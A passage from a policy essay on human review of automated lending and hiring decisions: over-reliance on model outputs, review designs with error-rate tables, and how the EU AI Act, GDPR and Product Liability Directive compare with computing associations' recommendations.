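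This training can catch some confident errors. If the records show that the model is often wrong about self-employed people when it reports 95% confidence, the lender can learn to refer those cases to officers. But the training needs officers' decisions on cases that the model would normally decide alone, so the lender has to pay for some reviews that seem pointless. The training is also specific to particular officers, so it becomes less useful when they leave or change their habits. Neither method will find a kind of error that is missing from the lender's records.

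### Which remedies help?

Asking people to judge before they see the system's output has the best experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Green considers it promising. It does not eliminate over-reliance, however. The medical experts and many of the people in the West Point comparison had already given their own answers when wrong advice changed their minds.

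An officer who disagrees with the system also has to decide which answer is right. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the officer, working alone, in 15%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 1,850 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. Those disagreements expose 425 of the system's 500 errors, but in the other 1,425 the officer is wrong. She therefore needs a reason to prefer her own answer, such as a document the system did not have.

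According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, and can increase it otherwise. An officer can easily check the reason "two missed payments" against a bank statement, but can do little with a list of twenty weights. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in simulated parole decisions. However, it measures automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which includes agreement with right answers.

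A second reviewer can help or harm, depending on what the organisation lets her do. If both reviewers have the same error rates as the one at the beginning, and make mistakes independently, the results for 10,000 decisions are:

| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 320 | 926 | 1,106 |
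| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 80 | 24 | 444 |
| One reviewer, 2,000 least certain cases only | 104 | 87 | 483 |

Requiring a second reviewer to agree to each override makes the review mildly useful instead of harmful. It adds little work, because the second reviewer sees only the 675 decisions that the first wants to overturn. However, it loses 120 corrections, which is too many if an uncorrected error could send somebody to prison. It may also discourage officers from overriding at all, if asking for a colleague's agreement feels like asking for permission.

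Planted test cases mainly measure review, but they also improve it. An officer who checks 21 files a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time meets about one error a week, and may stop expecting any. Planted errors keep her alert, and airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage for the same reason. Planted errors show only how many she catches, so the lender also needs to plant correct decisions to learn how many errors she creates by overturning them. If she overturns 1% of 1,000 correct decisions, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, small enough to show that her rate is below the 2.1% limit. One officer would need nearly ten weeks to check that many files, so the lender would have to pool results across its staff.

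The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which experts gave way to wrong advice stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although their mistakes seemed to become larger. More time may therefore do little to help an officer who has nothing to check the score against. Feedback might help more. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a lender can tell an officer which of the loans she approved against the model's advice later defaulted.

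## Where do the recommendations and EU law agree, and where do they part?

The law decides how much a lender must test its model and its officers. The table compares the computing associations' main demands with the EU rules. Its entries on the AI Act follow Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it has stood since July 2026. The December 2027 date is for Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring.

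| Demand | What the associations recommended | What EU law compels | On whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Encouraged, for the procedure and for each decision | Reasons for a solely automated decision (GDPR); the system's role and the main elements of a decision based on a high-risk system (AI Act) | Controller; deployer | May 2018; August 2026 or December 2027 (unclear) |
| Documentation | Records of data sources, requirements, changes and tests | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Provider | December 2027 |
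| Testing before release | Rigorous validation and routine tests for discrimination | Tests against measures and limits set in advance; checks for bias | Provider | December 2027 |
| Independent verification | Required for systems critical to life and well-being | Outside assessment of biometric systems and some products; self-assessment for other Annex III uses | Provider | December 2027; August 2028 for products |
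| Third-party access | Help for outside testers, for example through a programming interface | Access to documents and data for authorities | Provider | December 2027 in practice |
| Stated confidence | A confidence level with every output | Overall accuracy, in the instructions for use | Provider | December 2027 |
| Human intervention | When the system's confidence is low | Limits on solely automated decisions with significant effects (GDPR); people able to override and stop the system (AI Act) | Controller; provider and deployer | May 2018; December 2027 |
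| Audit records | Data, models and decisions, so that an auditor can reproduce a result | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Provider and deployer | December 2027 |
| Redress | Ways to question a decision and obtain redress | A right to contest a solely automated decision (GDPR); a right to complain to an authority (AI Act) | Controller; authority | May 2018; August 2026 |
| Liability | Clear legal responsibility and a review of blanket disclaimers | Compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data | Manufacturer | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
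| Public supervisor | One European agency | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Member states and the Commission | August 2026 |

The two sides largely agree on documentation and on testing before release, and neither sets a passing score.

### Independent verification

The AI Act requires an outside check for many medical devices and, for now, for biometric systems. Providers assess all other Annex III systems themselves, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, where a failure could kill people. For those components, the Act requires less than Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommended.

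Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission move any of these uses to outside assessment without proposing a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors. How well self-assessment has worked will be hard to find out. If authorities inspected 60 randomly chosen self-assessed systems and found no serious fault, then by the rule of three, up to 5% of all such systems could still have one.

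Outside checks also have a weakness, because a provider of a biometric system can generally choose its notified body, and a lenient one may attract more customers. The Act partly avoids this for systems under the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. If one of those systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body and the provider pays. That seems better for every outside assessment, because the assessor would not depend on the provider for its next job.

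### Access for outside testers

The AI Act doesn't give outside researchers access to a company's own hiring or lending system. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data, where appropriate through a programming interface. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks haven't been enough. They must also protect the company's trade secrets.

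A researcher who suspects that a hiring tool disadvantages women therefore has two indirect routes. She can complain to the authority, which must take her complaint into account but doesn't have to test the tool or tell her the result of any test. Or she can persuade an equality body to investigate. If the documents don't settle the question, that body can ask the authority to organise a technical test, which the authority must do within a reasonable time.

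Some limits are justified, as Baeza-Yates and Matthews accept. Training data contain personal information, and a tester might help applicants game the system. Much of the risk disappears if researchers can only submit invented applications and never see real ones. Limiting the number of queries would not protect a simple model, because 21 well-chosen applications with exact scores are enough to reconstruct a logistic regression with 20 inputs. The lender would have to rely on the researcher's duty of confidentiality. EU law already gives vetted researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, so lawmakers have a precedent.

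### When a person has to step in

Baeza-Yates and Matthews want a person to intervene when the system's prediction is uncertain, whereas the GDPR requires human involvement when a decision seriously affects somebody. Suppose the lender's model gives a 95% probability that an applicant will default. Under the recommendation, the system could refuse her without human involvement. Under the GDPR, a person must normally be involved before she is refused. If an exception such as a contract applies, a person must review the refusal when she asks.

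When a system is unsure which of two departments should handle an application, the recommendation calls for a person, but the GDPR doesn't if the choice makes little difference to the applicant. The recommendation is better at directing officers to the cases where the model is weakest, though it protects people less well than the GDPR's test from mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

The AI Act does little to help a lender combine the two, because it requires only an overall accuracy figure and, "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output. A lender might therefore learn that its model gets 87% of cases right but not that a particular applicant resembles only 20 past borrowers.

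### Named duties and the power to withdraw a system

The recommendations mostly address institutions, developers or operators in general, while the AI Act assigns each duty to a provider, a deployer or another named party. Article 25 covers cases where these roles change. Suppose a firm sells a lender software that predicts who will reply to a marketing email, and the lender starts using it to decide on loans. The lender then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The firm must give the lender the necessary documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the software. The firm does not have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the software into a high-risk system.

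The Act also lets authorities intervene when a system is already in use. Baeza-Yates and Matthews ask organisations to write down when they would suspend a faulty system, but leave the decision to them. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its country.

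Article 82 goes further by covering systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must require the company to remove the danger, which partly makes up for the vague testing rules. Suppose the lender allows its model to refuse up to 30% of the borrowers who would repay, and the model meets that generous limit. The authority could still demand changes if it showed that the refusals endangered people's fundamental rights, for example through discrimination.

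### Who pays for the harm?

Larus and colleagues wanted lawmakers to revise or reject the blanket disclaimers that come with almost all software. The EU has now done so for some kinds of harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. Its manufacturer must compensate people for damage that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and no contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

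Suppose a self-driving car misreads a stop sign with a few marks on it and hits a pedestrian. She has to prove that the car was defective, that she was hurt and that the defect caused her injury. Several rules make this easier:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the car was defective.
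- The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Although learned systems often fail in ways that surprise their makers, this defence would be hard to use here because Larus and colleagues described the same failure in 2018. According to the directive's preamble, in the version from the Council of the EU, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

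Larus and colleagues also asked whether the same liability standards should apply to open-source software. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a carmaker that builds such software into its cars is liable for defects in it, so the pedestrian can still sue the carmaker.

The directive covers three kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
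- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work; and
- the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan might borrow €10,000 elsewhere for a year at 14% interest instead of 6%, and pay €800 more. Under the preamble, a purely economic loss like this doesn't trigger liability by itself, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. If the refusal led to diagnosed depression, she might try to claim for that. But she would have to prove that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and it is hard to see a credit score as unsafe in that sense.

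The ban on disclaimers doesn't help the lender either, because the directive compensates only natural persons. The directive doesn't stop a software firm from selling the lender a credit model under a contract that rejects all liability for wrong predictions. So the disclaimers that Larus and colleagues objected to will become much less effective for cars but remain usable in the credit market.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the applicant more. Which harms deserve compensation would still have depended on each country's law, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

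The applicant may have other claims. She is entitled to compensation under the GDPR if the lender broke its rules and this caused her damage, for example if the lender refused her automatically and no exception applied. Equality law may help if the lender discriminated against her. But if the lender followed every rule and its model was simply wrong about her, she will probably get nothing. There is a case for this, because a lender generally has no duty to lend, and if it had to compensate every good customer it turned away, it might lend to more people who can't repay. Still, the law gives the lender little financial reason to look for such mistakes.

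### One agency or many supervisors?

Larus and colleagues proposed a single European agency, but the AI Act divides supervision among many bodies. The national financial supervisor normally oversees a bank's credit model, while the data protection authority enforces the GDPR. The data protection authority or a similarly independent body supervises police face recognition. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems used by the EU institutions.

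The AI Office has sole responsibility for two kinds of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with exceptions that include banks and the police. The second is systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

If a company that develops a language model sells a hiring tool built on it, the AI Office supervises the company, and a national authority supervises the employers who use the tool. If a small firm builds a similar tool on a model it rents, the national authority supervises both the firm and the employers. When that authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant.

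For lending, this division has an advantage, because financial supervisors already know credit models. But they usually focus on whether banks stay solvent, and a bank can turn away thousands of good customers without endangering its solvency. Member states are allowed to give the task to another authority, and those concerned about wrongful refusals might consider doing so.

The AI Office differs from the agency that Larus and colleagues had in mind. It is part of the Commission, which also proposes AI laws, and it doesn't supervise most lenders or employers. The Commission must report by August 2029 on whether the EU needs a separate agency.

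### Powers and penalties

The white paper did not specify what powers its proposed agency would have, but today's supervisors can inspect companies and fine them. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

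The maximum fines under the AI Act depend on the offence:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most of the duties on high-risk systems; and
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority misleading information.

The higher of the two figures applies to large companies, and generally the lower to smaller ones. A lender with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of up to €3 million for failing to test its model if it has 700 employees, and up to €15 million if it has 800. The Commission can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

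The duties to assess effects on fundamental rights and to explain decisions matter to applicants, but neither carries the €15 million fine. National law sets the penalty if a lender ignores either one. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them. Each member state also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits office might face no fine.

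The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Office's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. The main duties for credit and hiring systems start to apply sixteen months later, and until then neither the Office nor the national authorities can punish a company for failing to meet them.

### Too little or too much?

Some critics want stricter rules. ACM's European policy committee considers the Act too static for AI agents, and Informatics Europe wants academics to be able to veto technical standards that affect fundamental rights. A broader objection is that self-assessment lets companies certify their own work. Later checks by an authority can make up for this only if the authority has enough skilled staff. The Commission must report on the authorities' resources by August 2028, eight months after the duties for credit and hiring begin.

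Others think the Act costs too much or came too early. Cooley reports that industry and member states had serious concerns about the pace because the standards were late. The two camps then fought over the details of the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules themselves. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but simplified the procedure. That was a sensible compromise, because an authority can hardly check a wrong exemption if it doesn't know the system exists.

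Informatics Europe wanted to keep AI literacy as a duty, and the EU kept a weaker version of it. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level. One reason lawmakers gave was the burden on smaller companies.

The complaints about vagueness and cost overlap, because a company that doesn't know what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is may pay for tests that nobody needs, or stop testing too soon. Clearer standards would help in both cases, but they wouldn't settle the dispute over outside checks, which cost money however clear the rules are. If an independent assessment cost €100,000, a lender that handled 50,000 applications in a year would pay €2 per application, while one that handled 500 would pay €200. A software firm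 that sells one model to many lenders could spread the cost even further. Cost is therefore a good argument for sparing small lenders that build their own models, but a weak one for sparing large lenders and software firms.
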